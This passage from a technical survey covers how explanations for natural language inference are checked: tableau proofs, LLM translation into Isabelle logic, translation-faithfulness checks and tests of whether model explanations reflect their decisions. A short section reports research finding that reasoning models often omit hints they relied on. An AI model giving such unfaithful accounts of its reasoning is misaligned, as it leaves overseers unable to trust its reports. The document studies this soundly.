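| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on prose solutions | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on symbolic solutions | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 answered at least 77% of the questions correctly on each of the study's four benchmarks, so many of its correct answers probably came with at least one step that the judge considered invalid. Training on worked solutions made steps valid more often but also added more unused steps. Unused steps do not make a proof wrong, and a program could remove them from a tableau by tracing back from the entries that close each branch.

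The judge agreed with a manual check on more than 98% of 200 steps. That is high for a single step, but errors accumulate over a long proof. If the judge is right about each step 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a valid 15-step proof only about 74% of the time. This could lower the "all valid" scores noticeably, but not nearly enough to explain a score of 13%. Zhou and colleagues also report a single accuracy for valid and invalid steps together, so we can't tell how many invalid steps the judge misses.

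### What rules decide and what models decide

All of these systems use some fixed rules, but they differ in what they leave to a model:

| System | Decided by fixed rules | Decided by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tableau checker | starting entries, spans, steps, closed branches | lexical relations, if no dictionary or person judges them |
| ProoFVer | verdict from the relations | relation between each pair of spans |
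| MorphNLI | overall label from the step labels | label of each edit |
| PCRLLM | grade of each step | reading of the problem |
| Arkoudas and Batzoglou's checker | every step | nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues' study | relevance | validity and atomicity |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou can rely entirely on rules because their problems use abstract letters such as A and B, which need no parser or dictionary. Any method for ordinary sentences needs a parser and a dictionary, or a model that replaces them.

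A rule-based check always gives the same result for the same proof, and anyone can trace a mistake to a particular rule and correct it for all proofs. A model can judge steps that no rule covers, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the proof. If both models treat "hover" as excluding "high", the check will accept the false relation. A tableau checker reduces this risk by using a model only to judge lexical relations. In the birds proof, the model answers two short questions, and a person can review the answers without reading the proof.

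## Translating free-text rationales into logic so that a prover can check them

The best argument against Abzianidze's view of free text is that a program can check a prose explanation without comparing it with a reference explanation. A language model translates the premise, the hypothesis and the explanation into logical formulas, a step called *autoformalisation*. A theorem prover then tests whether the premise and explanation prove the hypothesis. The explanation can use any wording and give any valid reason. Since 2024, researchers have built several systems that do this and tested them on e-SNLI, the dataset whose explanations BLEU fails to grade. The prover is reliable, so the strength of the objection depends on how accurate the translation is.

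### What the prover tests

An explanation of an entailment passes if it meets two conditions:

- The premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis.
- The premise and the explanation do not contradict each other.

The second condition is necessary because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic. If the premise is that a man leans over a truck and the explanation is that no man ever leans over a truck, the two together prove every hypothesis.

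The test also applies to contradictions, where the premise and explanation must prove that the hypothesis is false. It does not suit neutral pairs, because their explanations have to show that the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true, and failing to find a proof does not show that.

Some worthless explanations pass the prover's check. One of the empty templates that Camburu and colleagues filtered out of e-SNLI was "[premise] implies [hypothesis]". Translated into logic, this template always passes, because a premise P and "if P then H" prove the hypothesis H. An irrelevant explanation also passes if the premise alone entails the hypothesis, but a program can catch this case by checking whether the proof uses the explanation.

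In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, researchers in computational semantics formalised human-written e-SNLI explanations of entailments by hand. They judged 62.74% of the arguments valid, although half of those contained redundant premises, often because the explanation only repeated the hypothesis. Another 17.65% lacked a plausible premise, 9.80% contained a logical error such as a reversed implication, and 9.80% contained no recognisable argument.

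Two annotators chose the same category for 75% of the e-SNLI examples they both judged, so even experts have to use judgement. The explanation for a science question about bean plants, for example, says that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. The researchers read this as "affects *only* its acquired characteristics", because the argument could not work otherwise. They cited the principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes the best sense of an argument.

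### From prose to an Isabelle proof

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, introduced Explanation-Refiner, which automates the whole process. Its successor, Faithful-Refiner, comes from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*. Both use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs, and both work in four stages:

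1. *Autoformalisation.* A language model turns each sentence of the explanation into an axiom, a statement that the prover takes as true. "A violin is an instrument", for example, becomes "for every x, if x is a violin, then x is an instrument". The premise becomes an assumption and the hypothesis becomes the goal.
2. *Syntax and consistency.* Isabelle reports errors such as missing brackets, and the language model corrects them. Faithful-Refiner also replaces the goal with "False" and tries to prove that. If it succeeds, the formulas contradict each other and the model has to revise them.
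3. *Proof search.* In Explanation-Refiner, the language model writes the proof and Isabelle checks each step. Faithful-Refiner first runs several automatic provers on the goal. If they all fail, the model writes an outline and the provers try to fill in each step.
4. *Revision.* If a step still fails, the language model receives that step as feedback, rewrites the explanation, and the process starts again, for up to ten rounds.

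In the consistency check, a proof of "False" establishes a contradiction, but failing to find a proof does not establish consistency, because the provers may miss a contradiction that exists.

### The step from "pickup truck" to "truck"

One e-SNLI pair shows how much depends on the first stage. The premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck", and the label is entailment. The worker's explanation was "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

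A cautious translation might look like this, leaving out the vest. Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then":

```
Premise       ∃x ∃y (Man(x) ∧ PickupTruck(y) ∧ LeansOver(x, y))
Explanation   ∀x ∀y (Man(x) ∧ PickupTruck(y) ∧ LeansOver(x, y)
                     → Touches(x, y))
Hypothesis    ∃x ∃y (Man(x) ∧ Truck(y) ∧ Touches(x, y))
```

The premise and explanation prove that a man is touching a pickup truck. They do not prove that he is touching a truck, because `PickupTruck` and `Truck` are unrelated names as far as the prover is concerned. The proof needs one more axiom:

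```
Missing step  ∀y (PickupTruck(y) → Truck(y))
```

The explanation does not contain this step, so the test rejects it as incomplete. But another translator might split "pickup truck" into two properties:

```
Premise       ∃x ∃y (Man(x) ∧ Pickup(y) ∧ Truck(y) ∧ LeansOver(x, y))
Explanation   ∀x ∀y (Man(x) ∧ Pickup(y) ∧ Truck(y) ∧ LeansOver(x, y)
                     → Touches(x, y))
```

The proof now succeeds with the same hypothesis because the translator supplied the missing step by writing `Truck(y)` into the premise, but the success is credited to the explanation. The prover cannot detect the translator's addition because it receives only the formulas.

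The help is harmless here, since every pickup truck is a truck. Human graders would probably not ask for the step, because Camburu and colleagues' instructions required a justification only for parts of the hypothesis that are missing from the premise, and "truck" occurs in both. However, a translator that always splits such phrases would also classify a toy truck as a truck. Whether a split is safe depends on the phrase, and here the language model decides without leaving a record.

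The word "implies" causes a second difficulty. Both translations of the explanation state that every man who leans over a pickup truck touches it. That is false, because a man can lean over a truck to look inside without touching it. "Usually touches" would be more accurate, but then the proof would fail. The explanation therefore passes only if the translator overstates the facts. This must happen often in e-SNLI, where many explanations rely on what is typical.

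### Validity before and after revision

Quan and colleagues tested both systems on 100 human-written explanations from each of three datasets. Explanations in e-SNLI are usually one sentence long. QASC and WorldTree contain explanations of answers to school science questions, with about two sentences per explanation in QASC and up to 16 in WorldTree. The table gives the share of explanations that the prover accepted before and after revision.

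| System and language model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, GPT-4o | 39% → 89% | 10% → 79% | 9% → 56% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

The higher figures are easy to misread, because they describe explanations that a language model has rewritten. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is about a woman looking through a photo album, and the hypothesis is that there is a lady with a book. The original explanation was that the lady is looking through a photo album, "which is a type of book". Explanation-Refiner rejected it and, after two revisions, accepted a version that makes three points:

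- The word "lady" can describe a woman.
- Photo albums count as books.
- Any woman who looks through a photo album has a book with her.

The revised explanation is more complete, but the worker did not make the last point, and most readers would not notice if it were missing. Accepting this version shows that the system can repair an explanation, but it is not a reason to grade the original higher.

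Repair can also be used for its own sake, such as to improve the explanations in a dataset. Quan and colleagues had people check the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had revised successfully. All of those from e-SNLI and WorldTree agreed with common sense, and none from e-SNLI merely repeated the premise and hypothesis. About 2% of those from QASC contained a false statement, such as that all tetrapods have four limbs, when snakes are tetrapods too.

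The initial acceptance rates are the ones that matter for grading, and they depend heavily on the system. In the 2025 experiments, the share of e-SNLI explanations initially accepted ranged from 13% for Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4o-mini to 41% for Faithful-Refiner with DeepSeek-V3. The explanations were the same each time, so the difference comes from the translation and the proof search. Both rates are well below the 63% of explanations that experts had judged valid in a sample drawn by the same method.

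Syntax errors explain part of the shortfall, since a single misplaced bracket can stop a proof. In the 2024 study, up to three rounds of correction removed as much as 69% of these errors on e-SNLI, 62% on QASC and 55% on WorldTree. The translation model's ability matters even more. Llama2-70b could repair 7% of e-SNLI explanations when it also translated them into logic, but 65% when GPT-4, a much stronger model, did the translation. A rejection in the first round may therefore mean that the explanation is incomplete, that the translation is wrong, or that the prover failed to find a proof.

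### Mistranslations that the prover accepts

Syntax errors are easy to detect, but a well-formed formula can still mean something different from its sentence. In an example from Quan and colleagues, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the explanation is that a man and woman are at the park. The axiom states only that there exist a man, a woman and a park such that both people are at the park, so they need not be the couple on the bench.

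Faithful-Refiner includes a step in which the language model checks whether words like "all" and "some" have the right scope. Removing this step increased quantifier errors in DeepSeek-V3's translations by 6 to 10 percentage points, to 16% on e-SNLI, 35% on QASC and 38% on WorldTree. The share of explanations that the prover finally accepted hardly changed, from 95% to 96%, 90% to 93% and 73% to 70% respectively. A prover's acceptance rate is therefore a poor indicator of this kind of error, which people found only by reading the formulas.

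The researchers also measured the accuracy of the translations automatically, by using fixed rules to turn the formulas back into sentences and calculating how similar these were to the originals. On e-SNLI, the average similarity was 0.79 for Faithful-Refiner and 0.67 for Explanation-Refiner. The improvement is probably real, but this method compares wordings, which translation into logic was supposed to avoid. For example, replacing "some" with "all" changes a sentence's meaning but may barely affect its similarity score, because only one word differs.

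*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) measured acceptance and accuracy separately on e-SNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the formulas and revised them up to five times, while GPT-5.4-mini checked, among other things, whether each formula matched its sentence. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the final versions, but only 63.3% were both accepted and judged true to the source. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also made this final judgment, outside the revision process.

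Even the 63.3% may be too high. On e-SNLI, the judge agreed with human annotation only 70.2% of the time and passed 39.2% of the translations that people considered wrong. In the human-annotated sample, apparently only about 25 problems, 52% of the final versions were correct. Revision had fixed 16% of the problems and broken 8% that had been correct.

The acceptance rate of 99.7% is suspiciously high. Experts had found over a third of e-SNLI explanations of entailments logically invalid as written, so if the explanations in this study were similar, an accurate translation should have left many of them without a proof. Xu and colleagues describe one way a translation can make such an explanation provable, an instance of the pickup truck problem in a working system. On one problem, a revision meant to repair the chain of reasoning added the premise `Human x`, which was not in the source, and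 the model that compares formulas with sentences did not flag it.

Their checks still help. Without the one that compares each formula with its sentence, the share of e-SNLI problems that ended with a wrong translation that no check caught rose from 10.7% to 28.0%.

### How the choice of logic affects the verdict

The logic itself can also supply a missing step. Suppose someone explains that a student may submit an assignment because they are obliged to. In first-order logic, this explanation is incomplete without an extra axiom stating that whatever is obligatory is permitted. KD, a logic designed for reasoning about obligations, has this principle built in, so the explanation is complete as it stands.

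Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, extended Faithful-Refiner to four logics and tested it on 103 cases. Of these, 47 were about bioethics, and the rest covered other kinds of reasoning, including some common-sense problems adapted from e-SNLI. With up to three revisions, the best combination, GPT-4o with the logic KD, produced valid explanations for 77.67% of the cases. This rate includes revised explanations, so it does not measure how many of the originals were valid. First-order logic led to fewer valid explanations overall but worked best for common-sense problems, so it suits the everyday scenes in e-SNLI.

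The choice of logic also affected the content of the revised explanation. In one case, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment, and the explanation must show that doctors ought to give it. GPT-4o added an exception for refusals made without mental competence when it used first-order logic, and a rule deriving the obligation to provide the treatment from its benefit when it used KD. Both additions are reasonable, but they fill different gaps in the argument. Farjami and colleagues did not evaluate whether people would find either natural.

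### Checking the translation

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests translations directly. One language model describes a formal statement in English without seeing the original text, and a second model compares the description with the original. Hiding the text is meant to keep the first model from reading the text's meaning into the formula, as models that have seen it tend to do. On competition mathematics in Isabelle, the method scored 91.3, compared with 81.5 for a single model given both the text and the formula. The score is the average of the percentages of faithful and unfaithful translations identified correctly.

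But it would probably not catch the truck step. A blind description of the second translation would mention something that is both a pickup and a truck, which most judges would accept as describing a pickup truck.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) instead tests a formula by checking what it implies and what implies it. On 2,183 pairs of mathematical statements and formulas, this method detected 89.6% of the formulas with altered meanings and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model used as a judge detected 63.3% of the altered formulas. In the truck example, a suitable test would be whether the premise alone implies that the man is leaning over a truck. It does in the second translation but not in the first. But the test can identify the right translation only if someone has already decided what the English sentence implies.

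*FOL-Proof* makes that decision with a hand-written grammar of English and a solver instead of a language model. The grammar produces the possible logical readings of a sentence, and the solver checks whether the proposed formula is equivalent to one of them. If a sentence is ambiguous, the program accepts a translation of any of these readings. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a possibly different one. On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing one deliberate error, the program made no mistakes. The best language-model judge got 74.4% right, but the judges were small models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, and stronger ones would probably do better.

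*FOL-Proof* achieves this accuracy partly by declining to answer. A reasoning program that answered only the questions for which *FOL-Proof* had certified every sentence got them all right, but these made up only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker and 56.7% in PrOntoQA, three datasets with simple, regular English. *FOL-Proof* also needs a set of conventions for each type of text and does not recognise synonyms in general. The loosely written explanations in e-SNLI would be much harder to handle.

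A proof can depart from the explanation's reasoning even when the formulas are accurate. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid argues by contradiction, but a formal proof can reach the same result by reflecting the triangle onto itself. A proof checker accepts both, so passing the check shows only that the theorem is true. To test Euclid's argument, the researchers require a formal step for each claim in the text, in the same order and with each cited theorem already in place. They found at least 52 gaps in the proofs of the first three books of the *Elements*.

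Mao and colleagues argue that a formal proof cannot be completely faithful to prose, because prose leaves out steps that a formal proof must include. If Euclid's proofs need such additions, a one-sentence explanation by an online worker will need them too.

### Where the variability of prose returns

Translation into logic handles alternative reasons better than comparing a rationale with a reference does, because a prover can accept any valid argument, even one that differs from the reference. The prover can also identify the step that fails, which can't be read from a score alone.

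Paraphrase is still a problem, but it must now be handled during translation. If the premise describes a man as "standing" and the explanation describes him as "on his feet", the translator must use the same predicate for both or add an axiom that connects them. Either way, a language model has to identify the two expressions as equivalent, just as a learned metric or a judge model does when it compares two explanations directly.

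Differences in how much detail explanations give are harder to handle. In the example of the man standing on his motorbike, the hypothesis is that he is sitting in a car. "A man cannot be both standing and sitting" proves the contradiction once the translator assumes that both sentences are about the same man. "A motorbike is not a car" does not prove it, because it doesn't rule out being on a motorbike and in a car at the same time. People accept both explanations, but the second would fail if translated strictly. A more lenient translator would add the missing step, but might do the same for an inadequate explanation.

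Translation therefore shows that a program can check free text, but not that it can grade explanations accurately without a structured format. On the best available evidence, about half to two thirds of the e-SNLI translations keep the meaning, too few to trust the verdict on any single explanation. The results would be easier to trust if the translator had to list every axiom that doesn't come from the text, as a tableau checker lists the lexical relations it relies on. A person could then approve "every pickup truck is a truck" once for the whole dataset, and decide separately whether an explanation that leaves it out deserves full marks.

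## What a good explanation score does and does not show

If a system scores 90% for its explanations on an NLI benchmark, the score may be evidence that its labels are right, that its proofs are valid, that it reached its answers in the way it explains, or that its explanations help people. How strongly the score supports each conclusion depends on what the benchmark measured and which sentence pairs it left out.

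### Right labels and valid proofs

If every branch of a tableau closes and the lexical relations it uses are true, the resulting label is right, at least for the parser's reading of the two sentences. The dataset's label usually records what most annotators chose, which may differ. Abzianidze would let LangPro's label override the annotators' when experts agree with it. People often fail at modus tollens, for example, but Abzianidze sees no reason to simplify a benchmark to fit their judgments.

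This is convincing when annotators made a mistake, but they may instead have read the sentences differently. For example, one SICK pair has a sentence about a couple not looking at a map and another about a couple looking at one. The pair's "neutral" label is right if the sentences describe two different couples.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examines 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, each labelled by 100 people. In one pair, the premise is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis is that some of these offices are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. "Can be" may suggest that the offices are not always helpful, or it may be a recommendation. Strictly, neither the hypothesis nor its denial follows from the premise, but both minority answers have some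 basis in the wording.

Most disagreements between annotators do not seem to come from mistakes about words such as "not", "few" and "most", which a prover would be good at settling. Choi sorted the hypotheses by monotonicity and found that it explained only 3–4% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. Annotators had also reviewed the labels for 498 of the pairs in a second round. For about 65% of the 333 pairs with conflicting labels, they considered none of the labels an error.

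These results come from pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so they do not describe NLI data in general. A measure of disagreement also cannot detect a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and such mistakes may be common with modus tollens. Still, the results suggest that experts should check both whether LangPro's proof is sound and whether the annotators' label fits a reasonable reading. If the label fits, the dataset could keep both labels and state which reading the proof assumes.

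A high score shows that most proofs are valid on some measures but not on others. If 90% of a system's trees match correct references in full, at least 90% are valid. But an average step F-score of 0.9 could mean that nine proofs in ten are perfect, or that every proof has one wrong step in ten and none proves its label. The share of proofs that a checker accepts is better evidence of validity, if someone has also judged the lexical relations.

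### Proofs that produce the answer

A model can write a valid proof for an answer it reached by a shortcut. ProofWriter, which solves RuleTaker's problems about facts and rules, has two versions that differ in how the proof relates to the answer.

The all-at-once version writes the answer before the proof, so nothing makes the answer depend on the proof.

The iterative version generates one conclusion at a time. From "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind", the model generates "Charlie is kind". The software adds this sentence to the text and runs the model again, until the model generates no new conclusions. The software then looks for the statement in question, or its negation, among the conclusions. If the statement is "Charlie is quiet" and it is among them, the answer is "true", and the proof consists of the steps that led to it.

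Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful by definition, because they consist of inferences the model made to reach the answer. This is true of the sequence of steps, but a neural network makes each inference, and the proof does not show how. The network could apply a rule because of a superficial cue. The guarantee also does not cover statements that the system cannot prove or refute, which it labels "unknown" or, in some versions of the dataset, "false" by default.

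A matching score does not reveal this advantage. On one test with questions up to depth 5, 97.2% of the all-at-once proofs matched a reference, compared with 95.4% of the iterative ones. The iterative version's advantage appeared when Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions only on questions up to depth 3. The table shows results for the dataset that allows the answer "unknown".

| Depth | All-at-once: right answer | All-at-once: matching proof | All-at-once: matching proof, every step accepted | Iterative: right answer | Iterative: matching proof |
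|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 66.1% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 16.4% | 98.8% | 86.4% |

At depth 5, the all-at-once version answered 93.7% of questions correctly but gave a proof matching a reference for only 35.1%. RuleTaker's references include every valid proof, so most of the correct answers came with a wrong proof that did not produce them.

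The "every step accepted" column comes from an experiment that tested whether the model accepts the steps in its own proofs. The researchers took each step of an all-at-once proof, gave the same model only the facts and rule used in that step, and asked it whether the step's conclusion was true. At depth 3, nearly all the matching proofs passed at every step, but at depth 5 fewer than half did.

The model almost never gets such one-step questions wrong, so most failures mean that it wrote a wrong intermediate conclusion beside the right fact and rule numbers, an error that the matching score does not count. Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can accept a step that it never used to reach its answer.

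A system that explains its labels with tableaux could adopt part of the iterative design by ignoring any label the model proposes and taking the label from whichever tableau closes, much as ProoFVer computes its verdict from its relations. The proof would then determine the system's label. This would not show how the model came to write the proof, because the model could still have predicted a label first and then generated a proof to fit it.

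### Testing whether explanations are faithful

Most systems that write prose explanations work more like the all-at-once version, and researchers have to test from the outside whether the explanation reflects the decision. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced two such tests in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* and applied them to small models trained on e-SNLI.

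The *counterfactual test* inserts a word or short phrase into the input. If the label changes, the new explanation should mention the insertion. In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. With "blue" inserted before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction" but explained that "a man is not a tall person". The explanation does not mention the colour, although adding it changed the label.

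The researchers found an insertion that changed the label for 61–67% of the test pairs, depending on the model setup. For 31–37% of all test pairs, they found an insertion that changed the label and that the explanation did not mention.

The *input reconstruction test* builds a new sentence pair from the explanation. One model explained a neutral label by saying that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", the same model answered "entailment", which contradicts its explanation. The test could build a pair from 39–45% of the explanations, and roughly a fifth of those failed.

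Neither test can prove that an explanation is faithful. The counterfactual test may also unfairly penalize some explanations, because an inserted word can make the model focus on another part of the sentence, and the explanation may correctly describe that part.

A model can also pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input, which always includes the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore measured whether explanations mention words that changed the label more often than words that did not. Repeating the input gets no credit on this measure, because a full copy includes both kinds of word equally often.

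The researchers tested 75 models on e-SNLI and two other datasets, and larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations. But even Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest, gave some that were clearly unfaithful. In one e-SNLI pair, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model changed its answer to "entailment", with a probability of 93.8%. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was also sweeping the ground in the original sentence.

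Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend might not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons. These are ordinary common-sense tasks, in which an accurate model probably has an acceptable reason for its answer.

Making explanations more like human ones can make them less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit inputs from e-SNLI and movie reviews just enough to change the label the model itself had given. If the edit changes the label, it has captured something the model's decision depends on. When prompted to identify the key words before editing, the models made edits that overlapped more with the words human annotators had highlighted but changed the label less often. A benchmark that compares explanations with human highlights would therefore have scored the less faithful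 ones higher.

The two qualities do not always conflict. Larger models did better on both, and the share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, but these steps can also leave out what decided the answer. In one common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Other models are even less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that write down a wrong step and still reach the right answer without correcting the step in writing. Models may also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which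 *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites as a finding by Boppana and colleagues.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result using ordinary questions with no planted hints. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would answer for a similar patient.

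Explanations from all 18 models made the predictions more accurate by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11–37% of the possible improvement. For example, an increase from 70% to 78% is 8 of a possible 30 points, or 27%. A model's own explanations helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that models have access to some information about their own decisions.

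However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, which killed four men instead of four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which again killed the men.

The results with and without hints are compatible, because an explanation can give useful information about a model's usual criteria and still omit what decided a particular answer.

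Changing the input can also reveal causes that no explanation mentions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it. The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none made it easier to predict the effect of such changes.

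A similar experiment would work for proof trees. Suppose a model explains the contradiction between "Many birds hover high" and "Few birds fly" with a correct tableau, and we then change the premise to "Many birds swim", which is compatible with few birds flying. If the model still answered "contradiction", it was probably responding to "many" and "few" and ignoring the relation between hovering and flying. If it answered "neutral", that would be some evidence that the proof reflects how the model decided, but other explanations would remain possible.

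### Whether explanations help people

Reference matching and proof checking involve no readers, so they cannot show that an explanation is useful to anyone. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested one kind of usefulness with 28 volunteers. The volunteers read a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

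| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted GPT-4's answer correctly | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but confidence rose considerably. Some of that rise may come from considering the same question twice, since everyone saw the explanation in the second round. The combination is still worrying, because people who feel they understand a system may check it less carefully.

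The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations help and when they mislead. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to correctly predict the answer to a question about guaranteed school lunches. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

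Hong and Roth also had two language models make the same kind of prediction. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30, far more than the 2 points for people. Part of this difference may arise because the models could decline to guess and probably did so less often with an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that a model standing in for a reader can make predictions without using the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' positive results also come from models, so they may not apply to people.

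ProoFVer's proofs helped readers much more, perhaps because its verdicts follow from its proofs, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Abzianidze describes tableau proofs as user-friendly but does not report testing them with readers. A study with readers should also measure whether they notice when a proof is wrong.

### Pairs without a proof

The score also doesn't show how well a system explains pairs that the benchmark leaves out. Abzianidze proposes tasks for explaining entailment and contradiction but leaves neutral pairs, which make up about a third of SNLI, to future research.

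Neutral pairs are difficult because the explanation has to show that two situations are possible. For the premise "Many birds fly" and the hypothesis "Many birds hover", both sentences would be true in one situation and only the premise in the other. The open branches of the two tableaux could supply these situations, but a branch may stay open because the prover lacks a rule or a fact. Someone would therefore have to judge whether each situation is really possible.

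People often just point out that the premise does not mention something. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts two sets of about 100 explanations by type of reasoning, and this type was the most common, at around 40%. A program cannot check such a reason just by looking for the missing words, because a premise can entail something without mentioning it.

A benchmark that leaves out neutral pairs also fails to penalize a system that invents a proof for every pair, because every pair in the benchmark has one. The benchmark should include some neutral pairs and count any proof of entailment or contradiction for them as a mistake.

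A benchmark built from a prover's successes, such as the proof bank, also leaves out every entailment and contradiction the prover cannot prove. Suppose a prover finds proofs for 3,000 of 10,000 problems, and a model gives correct proofs for 90% of those 3,000. We then know that the model gives correct proofs for 2,700 problems, or 27% of the total, but not how well it does on the other 7,000.

This can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system explains 90% of the provable problems correctly but only 20% of the others, while a second explains 80% and 60%. The first scores higher on the benchmark, but it explains only 41% of all 10,000 problems correctly, while the second explains 66%. This could easily happen if the first system had learned LangPro's rules and the second was better at everyday knowledge. To detect this, people would have to grade a random sample of explanations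 for the problems that the prover could not solve.
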